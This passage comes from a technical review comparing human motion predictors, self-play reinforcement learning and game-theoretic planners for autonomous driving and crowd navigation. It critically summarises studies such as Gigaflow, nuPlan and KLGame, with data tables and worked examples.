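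The tests used SUMMIT, a simulator of dense city traffic. Tran and colleagues collected nearly 60,000 training and validation scenarios in the same simulator, so differences between real and simulated traffic can't explain the results. In each experiment, the car drove 50 scenarios with each predictor. Of the two planners, RVO avoids the predicted paths without considering uncertainty, while DESPOT searches over many possible futures and accounts for how other road users might respond. The driving score averages safety, speed and smoothness.

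Open-loop error had no significant correlation with the driving score for either planner. With DESPOT, larger errors even tended to go with slightly better driving. Error on the predictions made while driving was a much better indicator of the score. Tran and colleagues explain this by the *dynamics gap*. A predictor affects how the robot drives, which affects how others respond and therefore what the predictor has to predict. They attribute 77 per cent of the disparity between open-loop error and driving performance to this gap for RVO, and 70 per cent for DESPOT.

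These percentages are less precise than they look, because they come from only eight predictors. The reported figures appear to imply correlations between error while driving and the driving score of about −0.77 for RVO and −0.51 for DESPOT. With eight data points, a correlation must be at least 0.71 in size to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Causation may also run both ways, because a car that drives smoothly may make the surrounding traffic easier to predict.

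Tran and colleagues then varied how much computing time DESPOT had. In the table, "10 times" means the simulator ran at a tenth of normal speed, which gave the planner ten times as long to compute.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Driving score, real time | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
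| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (a transformer network) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours in past data | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the two simple rules, constant velocity and constant acceleration, performed much better than the neural networks. With thirty times as long to plan, the LSTM slightly outperformed constant velocity, and HiVT nearly matched it. Most of the networks' disadvantage therefore came from their slowness, which faster hardware would reduce. But even with the extra time, no network beat constant acceleration.

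### A driving score that rewards poor forecasts

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a sharper conflict in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The open-loop score measures how well a planner predicts what the human driver of its own car did, rather than what other drivers will do. The closed-loop scores measure how well the planner drives among vehicles that either replay their recorded paths or react by a simple rule. All scores run from 0 to 100.

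| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (small network) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rule) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules and search) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's driving | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule more than twenty years old, predicted the human's driving least accurately of all but drove better than every learned planner in the study. The small network's errors accumulated while it drove, and in one example the car left the road within seconds. The rule sometimes chose a different lane from the human, which lowered its open-loop score but did no harm.

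PDM-Closed is the most relevant to human models, because it forecasts that every other road user will keep a constant velocity. It simulates 15 plans that combine five target speeds with three positions in the lane, picks the highest-scoring one, and brakes hard if it predicts a collision within two seconds. A version that added a learned forecast for the later part of the plan won the nuPlan competition in 2023.

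This success shows that a good planner can do well with a very crude forecast, but the test favoured PDM-Closed. It ranks its plans by a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's score. Influencing other vehicles also has little value in these simulations, because replayed vehicles never respond to the robot and reactive ones mainly keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. The human's driving scored only 80 among the reactive vehicles, which suggests that these vehicles don't respond to a car as the drivers in the recordings did.

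### When the planner hedges

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) say in *Closing the Loop* that many driving systems in use still have separate modules for prediction and planning, so an engineer can replace the predictor alone. They did this in 50 nuPlan scenes, each 15 seconds long, where the robot and another road user reached a crossing or merging point at nearly the same time. They trained the predictors on four other datasets.

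They also compared two planners. One plans around the single most probable path for each road user, while the other, a *contingency planner*, prepares a separate response for different possible paths but keeps the first moments of every response the same so it can delay choosing between them. Errors in the table are average distances in metres from the closest of six predicted paths, measured on the datasets used in training. Driving scores run from 0 to 1, and a scene scores 0 if the robot is at fault in a collision.

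| Predictor | Parameters | Error | Score, single-path planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | none | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 15.2 million | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 million | 0.53 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 65.2 million | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 million | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 1.5 million | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
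| Autobot-Mini | 0.74 million | 1.20 | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Simple motion rules | none | 2.23 to 3.89 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of predictor. Switching to the contingency planner improved the score with every predictor, and with six simple predictions per vehicle it scored as well as the single-path planner did with perfect predictions. Even with perfect predictions, the single-path planner caused collisions in 6 of the 50 scenes, so better prediction could not have prevented them.

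Accuracy mattered up to a point. The contingency planner drove better with every network than with the simple rules. Its performance declined once the average error in simulation exceeded about 1.3 metres, but reducing the error below that level brought little benefit. The planner drove better with MTR-Mini than with MTR, although MTR-Mini has 86 per cent fewer parameters and is slightly less accurate. This difference is too small to show that smaller models are better, since the planner caused four collisions when using MTR and one when using MTR-Mini.

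With the single-path planner, the constant-velocity rule tied for the best combined score among the real predictors, but it also caused the most collisions, 9 compared with MTR's 6. Many engineers would consider that difference decisive, and the combined score doesn't show it.

A test of isolated predictions can't detect inconsistency between successive forecasts. Autobot's forecasts changed about twice as much from one moment to the next as MTR's did. If the most probable path keeps switching between "changes lane" and "stays in lane", the single-path planner has to keep revising its plan, and the car drives jerkily. The contingency planner already allows for both paths. Tran and colleagues found little connection between consistency and driving performance with their own planners, so its importance seems to depend on how the planner uses the forecast.

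The other road users in this test replayed their recorded movements whatever the robot did. A predictor that correctly expects a driver to brake for a merging car would lead to a collision in the simulator, because the recorded driver would not brake. The test fairly measures how well a robot avoids traffic, but it penalises planners that rely on influencing other drivers, as theory-of-mind planners aim to do.

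### Planning around people at the wheel

Influence is easier to test with a real person driving the other car. Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied a manoeuvre in which two cars start side by side and must swap lanes before the road divides. Either car can go first, and nobody knows at the start which one will. The team recorded 1,105 of these encounters between pairs of people in a driving simulator and trained a network to generate possible human responses to a given robot plan.

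Schmerling and colleagues' planner looks 1.5 seconds ahead. It simulates nearly 100,000 human responses every 0.3 seconds, averages each robot plan's score over those responses, and starts on the plan with the best average. Its main difference from the theory-of-mind planner of Sadigh and colleagues is that it considers many possible responses instead of only the driver's single best one. As in the example with gaps of 10 and 20 metres, planning for one outcome can be dangerous when a very different one is also likely. The network also uses the history of the encounter, which the usual reward model ignores, but Schmerling and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs considerably more data.

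Schmerling and colleagues demonstrated the planner with people driving the other car in the simulator. But they were unsure how best to score the task numerically, since a smooth and courteous lane swap isn't necessarily the fastest or the safest. Without an agreed measure, a demonstration like this can show that a learned predictor is usable, but not whether it is better than a theory-of-mind model.

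The planner later ran on a full-sized test vehicle, according to *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction* (2020). *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018) notes that the planner updates only about three times a second and weighs safety against other goals. The paper therefore adds a real-time controller with a separate safety constraint, designed to keep the car out of positions where a collision may become unavoidable, such as close behind a slower car that might brake. This kind of controller reduces the harm a wrong prediction can do, so the robot's safety depends less on the predictor's accuracy.

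User studies of theory-of-mind planners provide more evidence about the robot's influence on people than about the accuracy of its predictions. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, a companion study to their 2016 work, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues had the robot nudge into a driver's lane to find out how the driver would react. Their user study suggested that this gave significantly better estimates of people's driving styles than watching passively. Nudging might help the robot that always waits, but it involves provoking real drivers.

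However, this influence may not last. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) tested planners of this game-theoretic kind over repeated encounters. Twelve people drove a simulator in person, after practising until they were expert at it, and others chose online whether to yield to the robot or pass it. The robot influenced people at first, but online participants learned to ignore its manoeuvres, and those in person learned to anticipate and avoid them. A model with fixed weights can't represent this learning, and neither can a black-box model trained only on first encounters. A planner could therefore do well in a short user study but badly with commuters who meet the same robot cars every day.

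### Robots among people on foot

Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, tested prediction in 120 trials on a physical robot that balances on a ball. The robot had to cross a 3.6 by 4.5 metre space while people walked through it. In some trials three people walked naturally, in others one person walked straight ahead without avoiding the robot, and in the rest one person suddenly turned back. The robot predicted people's movements with either a constant-velocity rule or Social GAN, a neural network that generates possible paths for everyone present, including the robot.

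With 20 guesses per forecast, the network's average error was 17 to 34 per cent lower than the rule's. But the robot was not significantly faster when it used the network, or significantly safer, as measured by how close it came to anyone. With 10 to 20 trials for each predictor in each condition, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Lower errors were loosely associated with safer and faster trips.

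The network's advantage in accuracy may also be smaller than it looks. The study's offline and simulated tests measured the error of the closest guess, but a robot can't know in advance which guess will be closest. When the network made only one guess, it was more accurate than the rule with the three people walking naturally, but less accurate in the other two conditions. Poddar and colleagues also point out that the network forecasts the robot's movement as well as the people's. If the planner then chooses a different path for the robot, the network's forecast of the people may no longer apply. They added a penalty for departing from the network's forecast of the robot, but the penalty sometimes conflicted with the robot's other objectives.

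A much larger study came closer to comparing the two kinds of human model directly. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, analysed data from 80 people, who worked in pairs in a space 3.5 metres square. They built block towers at tables while a robot moved between the tables. Half the participants were in Michigan, with a slim 24.5-kilogram robot, and half were in Toulouse, with a bulky 227-kilogram one. Each pair completed one trial with each of five versions of the same planner.

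One version ignored people. Two used simple rules, one assuming that people stand still and the other that they keep their current velocity. Another used the Human Scene Transformer, a black-box network trained on recordings of pedestrians. The last used CoHAN, which predicts people's movements by finding paths that minimise a shared set of costs for the people and the robot. CoHAN resembles a theory-of-mind model in assuming that people pursue an objective, but the researchers did not infer that objective from the participants. The table shows each predictor's average displacement error in metres.

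| Predictor | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| People stand still | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Human Scene Transformer | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| CoHAN | 1.51 | 0.95 |

Constant-velocity prediction was the most accurate at both sites. People and teams completed fewer tasks per second when prediction error was lower, and error was not significantly related to how uncomfortable people felt or how much workload they reported. The robot that ignored people produced the highest team productivity, presumably because it took direct routes and people moved around it. Its top speed was 0.3 metres per second, which gave people enough time to get out of its way, but the same strategy would be a poor one for a car.

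The link between lower error and lower productivity may be partly an artefact, because a person who is standing still or moving slowly is easier to predict to within a metre and also completes fewer tasks. Stratton and colleagues found another problem with the measure, because predictions with the same displacement error can have very different errors in speed and direction. If a prediction underestimates someone's speed, the robot may try to pass in front of them and block their way.

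CoHAN assumes that people and robots share the work of avoiding each other equally, an assumption that held better in Toulouse than in Michigan. The researchers measured how much each party changed course to prevent a predicted collision, with a negative score for moving towards one. In Toulouse the robot scored 0.18 and people scored 0.02. In Michigan the robot scored 0.03 and people scored −0.04, so on average people did not cooperate with it. CoHAN was among the most accurate predictors in Toulouse and the least accurate in Michigan. The researchers suspect that people found the smaller robot in Michigan easier to ignore, though the participants also differed between the sites.

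People reported more discomfort with CoHAN than with the simple rules. With the transformer, they reported about as much discomfort as with the simple rules but moved more smoothly. Stratton and colleagues believe the transformer coped better because its training data included uncooperative pedestrians. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because CoHAN updated its plan 8 times a second and the transformer 20 times, and the researchers did not adapt either model to the cramped workspace.

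## Model-free reinforcement learning in large traffic simulators

PPO came last in the 2019 and 2020 driving experiments, although it used far more data than either human model. Simulated driving has since become so easy to generate that needing a lot of it is hardly an objection. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a PPO policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without any recordings of people. They report that it beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks.

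These methods need less human data but more data overall. They still depend on a human model, because something has to drive the other cars during training. That may be copies of the policy, recorded tracks, a simple rule or a learned driver. If real people behave differently from that model, the policy faces covariate shift as soon as it is used outside the simulator.

### Training among copies

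The simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. Every hour it produces 7.2 million kilometres of driving, or about 42 years' worth. A full training run takes under ten days and costs under $8,000, based on the team's estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres.

One network controls every road user, as with the self-play agents for the cooking game. It receives the map, the agent's own route, and the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, but not their destinations or preferences. The reward's nine terms cover reaching waypoints, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, forward speed, reversing, red lights and time. Their weights vary at random from agent to agent, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. By design, up to 5 per cent of agents are also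 occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason.

Like the partners with hidden rewards in the cooking game, Gigaflow's drivers are in effect theory-of-mind models with randomly sampled weights.

The agents learned to handle other drivers well only late in training. In one test, cars in several blocked lanes had to merge into a single lane. The agents began to manage this after about 5 billion simulated steps and became reliable only by 100 billion. In the 2019 task, the performance of the theory-of-mind method typically levelled off at around 250 samples. The tasks differ too much for the ratio of these numbers to be meaningful, but model-free learning is clearly still inefficient, although this now matters little in simulation.

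### What the benchmark scores measure

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, without training it on any of them. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) lists its CARLA scores as 92 to 99 out of 100, depending on the set of routes. On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and its developers judged only five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

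The 2025 paper overstates these results by describing them as driving among recorded human drivers. In both nuPlan and Waymax, the Intelligent Driver Model, which is rule-based, controlled the other vehicles' speeds. Waymax's vehicles follow the paths that people took, but the model decides how they respond to the robot. CARLA's traffic also follows rules. The scores show that a policy trained among copies of itself can cope with several kinds of rule-following car it has never met. That is a real achievement, but it provides little evidence about how the policy would cope with people. The nuPlan test is also fairly easy. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) found that following the lane and checking for collisions is enough for a competitive score.

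In one test, Gigaflow's policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. The paper compares this with the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. But the other road users in that test were copies of the policy, with their rewards set to prioritise safety.

### A penalty for departing from human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, looked for a way to stop self-play settling into habits that no person shares. They first trained a behaviour-cloned policy $\tau$ on 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a new policy $\pi$ by self-play to maximise

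$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(o_t,a_t) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)\big)\Big],
\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\|\pi)=\sum_a \tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes, $a_t$ is its action and $r$ is the reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and grows as those probabilities become more different. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this difference matters.

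Suppose that, at a single decision, people push in 20 per cent of the time and give way otherwise. With $\lambda=0.06$, one of the values used, the best policy also pushes in 20 per cent of the time if doing so gains nothing. This rises to 40 per cent if pushing in gains 0.05 units of reward, and to 95 per cent if it gains 1, the full reward for reaching the destination. The policy therefore stays close to human behaviour when the options earn similar rewards, and mostly follows the reward when the difference is larger. This makes the penalty well suited to conventions, where two habits may be equally good as long as everyone shares one.

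However, the penalty is better at preserving actions people take than at excluding actions they never take. It becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to something people sometimes do. But if people always brake and the policy brakes only half the time, the divergence is just 0.69, which reduces the reward by about 0.04 units.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea at a larger scale in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. The table gives results on scenes not used in training. In the columns for recorded drivers, the policy controls one car and the other cars replay their recorded motion.

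| Study and policy | Human demonstrations | Collisions among copies | Collisions with recorded drivers | Off-road with recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, plain self-play | none | 8.9% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| 2024, with penalty | 30 minutes | 6.4% | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| 2026, plain self-play | none | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 2026, with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 2026, with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
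| 2026, with penalty | 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

Some of these collisions happen because a replayed car drives into the robot from behind. The 2026 penalty cut the rate of collisions that the robot caused from 2.1 per cent to 0.7 per cent with 30 minutes of data and 0.6 per cent with three hours. The rate was 1.6 per cent for an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. The remaining collisions were also milder, with the share involving a change in speed above 15 miles per hour falling from 23 per cent to 2 per cent.

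But the policy also left the road about twice as often and took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene instead of 3.8. The slower driving is partly an improvement, because reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, which makes a plain policy drive faster than people usually do.

From the earlier study to the later one, plain self-play's collision rate with recorded drivers fell by a factor of ten without any human demonstrations. That is a larger change than the penalty produced in either study. Scale may explain the drop, since the later study simulated 20 billion steps and the earlier one 140 million, but the later study also added a negative reward for crashing and changed which car the policy controlled.

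The thirty-minute figure also undercounts the human contribution, because both studies took starting positions and destinations from recorded traffic. *TerraTransfer* (2026) takes only map geometry from a driving dataset and generates the traffic and routes itself. At the other extreme, *SPACeR* (2025) keeps self-play close to a large learned model of human driving, which Cornelisse and colleagues say was trained on Waymo's full set of 500,000 scenes.

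### How each simulated driver can mislead

Copies of a policy can all follow the wrong convention. When two cars reach a junction together, giving priority to either the main road or the side road prevents a collision, as long as both cars follow the same rule. Sisask and colleagues trained Gigaflow-style policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to eventually deploy one. They staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line. The cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the yield lines changed the outcome in only one encounter.

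This behaviour is harmless among copies of the same policy, but on a real street, a policy that goes first from the side road would pull out in front of drivers who expect priority. The Tartu network is about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored far lower on CARLA, so a better-trained policy might behave differently. However, these encounters already produced no collisions, so the collision penalty would not push the policy towards a different convention during further training.

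Replayed cars never react, so a policy trained among them can learn that other drivers never give way. It can also learn the opposite, that gaps open by themselves. If a recorded driver slowed for a merging car that the policy now controls, the replayed driver will slow even if the merging car hangs back. In the 2026 study, policies trained among replayed cars caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with replayed traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of scenes where the other cars also ran the policy.

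The Intelligent Driver Model does react, but almost only to the vehicle ahead. Its acceleration is

$$a \;-\; a\,(v/v_{\text{desired}})^{\delta} \;-\; a\,(g_{\text{safe}}/g)^{2},$$

where $a$ is its maximum acceleration, $v$ its speed, $g$ the gap ahead and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gap it considers safe. The exponent $\delta$ sets how acceleration tails off near the desired speed. Suppose that $a$ is 1 metre per second squared and that the car is travelling at its desired speed. If a robot cuts in and leaves half the safe gap, the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If the robot leaves a quarter, the formula gives 16, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Unless the simulator caps the braking, a policy can learn that cutting in is safe because the car behind always stops in time.

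A learned driver can react in ways that no rule covers, but a policy can exploit the driver's errors, as a planner can, by cutting in wherever the driver wrongly gives way. Those errors can also build up when the learned driver interacts with copies of itself. The imitation model in the 2026 study collided in 4.4 per cent of scenes with replayed traffic and in 6.1 per cent when it controlled every car.

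Distelzweig and colleagues measured how much the choice matters by running each planner in several kinds of traffic. The scores are out of 100, on a thousand scenes selected for their interactions.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | Intelligent Driver Model | Learned drivers | Recorded tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 60 | 47 | 49 | 39 |
| PDM-Closed (rules and search) | 29 | 24 | 30 | 21 |
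| Learned imitation model | 33 | 28 | 36 | 38 |

They conclude that self-play policies with standard rewards overfit to their training partners, but the table supports this less strongly than it first appears. The self-play policy loses 35 per cent of its score when it moves from its own kind of traffic to recorded tracks, while PDM-Closed, which learned from none of this traffic, loses 29 per cent. Most of the drop may therefore be due to the difficulty of driving among cars that don't react. The self-play policy also had the highest score of the three in every kind of traffic.

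*DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play, in which a policy trains among copies of itself, with training a single car among a mixture of recorded and rule-based traffic. It found no consistent advantage for self-play.

### Whether variety can replace human data

If the simulated drivers vary widely enough, a real person is just one more variation, and the robot needs no explicit model of people. Gigaflow's results in unfamiliar rule-based traffic support this. *TerraZero* (2026) adds that a penalty based on recordings ties the policy to what people happened to do and limits what self-play can discover. Self-play may also make it easier to move a policy to a new place. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to another city through self-play on that city's maps.

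The proportions of different kinds of driver in the simulator matter as well as their range. Suppose a merge is worth 1 if the other driver gives way and −5 if they don't. Merging then has a positive expected value only when more than five drivers in six give way. If 90 per cent of simulated drivers do so, merging gains 0.4 on average, and the policy learns to merge. If only 60 per cent of real drivers do, the same policy loses 1.4 per merge on average, even though the simulation contained both kinds of driver.

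A policy could avoid this by working out which kind of driver it has met. Gigaflow's policy has limited means of doing so because it reacts only to current positions and speeds, with no memory of earlier behaviour. The alternative is to correct the proportions with human data. Estimating a share near 60 per cent to within 5 percentage points takes only about 370 independent encounters, which may partly explain why a small amount of human driving data helped so much in the 2026 study.

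The designers also guess the range of drivers. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's cars, cyclists and pedestrians all move by the same vehicle equations, so its pedestrians can't step sideways. *SHRED* gives each type its own movement, rewards and goals, which widens the range, but designers still choose it.

Conventions are the stronger reason to use human data. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes are in games where one player's gain is another's loss, whereas driving, like the cooking game, also requires coordination. Designers can write some conventions into the reward, as Gigaflow does for driving in the proper direction. Others are harder to specify. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a line, and they suggest learning this from human driving.

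A policy trained with varied simulated drivers seems to learn to avoid collisions with many kinds of driver, but it can't learn from them which of several workable conventions local people use. That information has to come from recordings of people or from a designer who knows the rules.

### Tests with real drivers

None of these studies tested a policy among live drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and make no claims about physical roads. Cornelisse and colleagues call transfer to the road an open question, and the Tartu team considers its collision rate too high for real traffic. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adapts a self-play policy to real camera images but keeps the planning part of the network fixed. The adaptation helps the car recognise its surroundings without changing what it has learned about other drivers.

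Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest an intermediate test in which people drive alongside the policy in virtual reality. Unlike recordings, this would show how people react to the policy, and it would put no one at risk. A few encounters could be enough to reveal that the policy follows a wrong convention. Showing that serious crashes are rare would take much longer. A test fleet would have to drive about 2.5 million kilometres without a single crash to establish with 95 per cent confidence that a policy crashes less often than once per 829,000 kilometres.

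## Methods that combine inferred goals with learned prediction

Some of the methods described so far mix approaches. Sun and colleagues' robot switches between a network and a planner, and Yang and colleagues' clones first learn to play well and then learn from people. Other methods combine inferred goals and learned behaviour more closely, using both to make a single forecast.

### Widening the forecast when a person departs from the model

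The simplest combination keeps a goal-based model and learns one of its parameters during the encounter. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) estimate the coefficient $\beta$ from Boltzmann rationality, which Dragan also suggests estimating during an interaction. Fisac and colleagues interpret $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its model, not as the person's rationality. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but a model that omits the spill can't explain the detour.

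After each action $u_H$, the robot updates its belief $b(\beta)$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) \propto b_{\text{old}}(\beta)\, P(u_H \mid x_H; \beta), \qquad P(u_H \mid x_H; \beta) \propto e^{\beta Q(x_H, u_H)}.$$

Here $Q$ is minus the total distance the person would walk to the goal if they started with that action. A one-metre step towards a distant goal adds nothing to the journey, a step to either side adds about 1 metre, and a step back adds 2. Suppose the person can take only these four steps, and the robot starts by treating three values of $\beta$ as equally likely.

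| Observations so far | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=10$ | Predicted chance that the next step is towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 60% |
| One step towards the goal | 15% | 30% | 56% | 75% |
| Two steps towards the goal | 5% | 21% | 74% | 86% |
| Two steps towards the goal, then one to the left | 23% | 76% | under 0.1% | 47% |

The step to the left almost rules out $\beta=10$, which gave it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The predicted chance of another step to the left rises from 5 to 21 per cent, so the robot leaves more room on that side. In practice, Fisac and colleagues use about ten values of $\beta$ and move the belief slowly back towards uniform, which gives older observations less weight.

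The planner rejects any point on its path where the predicted chance of a collision exceeds 1 per cent. This does not guarantee that the whole path has a risk below 1 per cent, because the method uses the risk at the path's most dangerous moment to approximate the risk of the whole path. Ten moments with a risk of 0.9 per cent each could give the path a total risk of up to 9 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

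They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, which either inferred $\beta$ or kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three versions performed similarly. When people walked around a spill the robot didn't know about, the version that inferred $\beta$ generally stayed further from them than the other two and also finished sooner. When people headed for a goal the robot didn't know about, all three were about equally safe, but inferring $\beta$ saved several seconds.

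Surprisingly, the robot with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05, which always treats its model as unreliable, came closer to people at the spill than the robot that inferred $\beta$. A likely reason is that a very low $\beta$ predicts a random walk, which covers little distance. After nine random one-metre steps, a person is typically about 3 metres from where they started, while someone walking straight to an unknown goal is 9 metres away. A low $\beta$ therefore removes the robot's false certainty, but it doesn't represent a person heading for a goal that the model doesn't include.

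The spill and the unknown goal are the closest equivalent of covariate shift for a model with a hand-written reward, and the method handled both fairly well. It doesn't account for the robot's influence on people at all, because the model assumes they don't react to it. The replayed walkers couldn't have reacted anyway. That assumption is reasonable for a small drone meant to keep out of the way, but a merging car using this model would never predict that a driver would make room.

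### Pulling a game towards recorded behaviour

Lidard, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games*, keep influence in the model. In their method, KLGame, every road user $i$ is a player with a policy $\pi^i$ that minimises

$$J^i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t l^i(x_t, u_t) + \lambda^i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^i(\cdot \mid x_t)\,\|\,\tilde\pi^i(\cdot \mid x_t)\big)\Big].$$

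The cost $l^i$ covers the player's own task, and $\tilde\pi^i$ is a reference policy, such as a network's forecast of what that player will do. The planner looks for an equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own policy. Because each policy responds to the current state, the driver doesn't have to know the robot's plan in advance, unlike the driver in Sadigh and colleagues' planner. The driver does have to anticipate correctly how the robot will respond.

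With the other players' policies fixed, a player's best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(u \mid x) \propto \tilde\pi(u \mid x)\, e^{-Q(x,u)/\lambda},$$

where $Q$ is now the expected total cost of an action. If the reference policy gives every action the same probability, this is Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. KLGame in effect starts from a learned forecast of what people do, where Boltzmann rationality starts from the assumption that all actions are equally likely until one considers their rewards.

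Suppose the forecast gives a driver a 20 per cent chance of pushing in and an 80 per cent chance of giving way, and the driver's reward is 1 unit higher for pushing in than for giving way.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of pushing in |
|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 22% |
| approaching infinity | 20% |

At the lower extreme, every player chooses the lowest-cost action regardless of the forecast. At the upper extreme, the players follow the forecast, including any collisions it contains, regardless of cost.

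Cornelisse and Vinitsky's self-play penalty also uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but with the two policies in the opposite order. Their version does little to discourage actions that people never take. KLGame rules those actions out, because an action with zero probability in the reference policy also has zero probability in the resulting policy. This prevents bizarre plans but could also prevent a sensible response to an emergency absent from the forecaster's training data.

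The forecast's confidence affects the plan as well as its average. Suppose the penalty on an acceleration $u$ is $\tfrac12(u+2)^2$, which is lowest at −2 metres per second squared, and the forecast is a bell curve centred on 0. With $\lambda=1$, a vague forecast with a standard deviation of 2 gives an average acceleration of −1.6, while a confident one with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives −0.4. A confident but wrong forecast in an unfamiliar place would therefore shift the plan a long way in the wrong direction. The designer can change $\lambda$ at any time, but KLGame has no mechanism for adjusting it when the forecasts become unreliable. An estimate of confidence like that of Fisac and colleagues might provide one.

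KLGame finds an exact equilibrium only when the dynamics are linear, the cost functions are quadratic and the reference policies are Gaussian. For real traffic, it solves a series of such approximations, using a tree of scenarios when the forecast contains several distinct possibilities. It ran ten times a second with about four road users. The computation per iteration grows with the cube of the number of players and the cube of the size of the state. Each car also adds to the state, so doubling the number of cars multiplies the computation by about 64.

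One of the tests shows that learned guidance can help a planner find a better plan, a benefit that has little to do with predicting people. Two cars approach a two-lane tollbooth. Both benefit from using different lanes, and the second strongly prefers lane 1. Leaving the centre of a lane incurs a penalty, so a planner that improves its plan in small steps may leave the first car in lane 1 as well. A reference policy that includes lane 2 helps the planner find the better solution. Lidard and colleagues report that, in simulated and recorded driving scenarios, KLGame used this kind of guidance more effectively than planners without the added term and accounted better for people who deviate from the best action.

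### Learning the driver's costs through the planner

KLGame combines a learned forecast with costs written by a designer, but other systems learn the costs too. Lidard and colleagues mention one that learns a cost model shared by everyone in a scene, so the costs can vary between scenes. They also describe work by Diehl and colleagues in which a deep network supplies a game's parameters and a solver computes several equilibria in parallel.

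The toy driver from the first section shows how this kind of training can work. That driver's best braking is $b^* = ka/c$, where $a$ is how far the robot has moved into the lane. Let a network look at the scene and output $k$, the weight on avoiding a collision. If the recorded driver braked by $b$, the squared error changes with $k$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dk}(b^*-b)^2 = 2(b^*-b)\,\frac{a}{c}.$$

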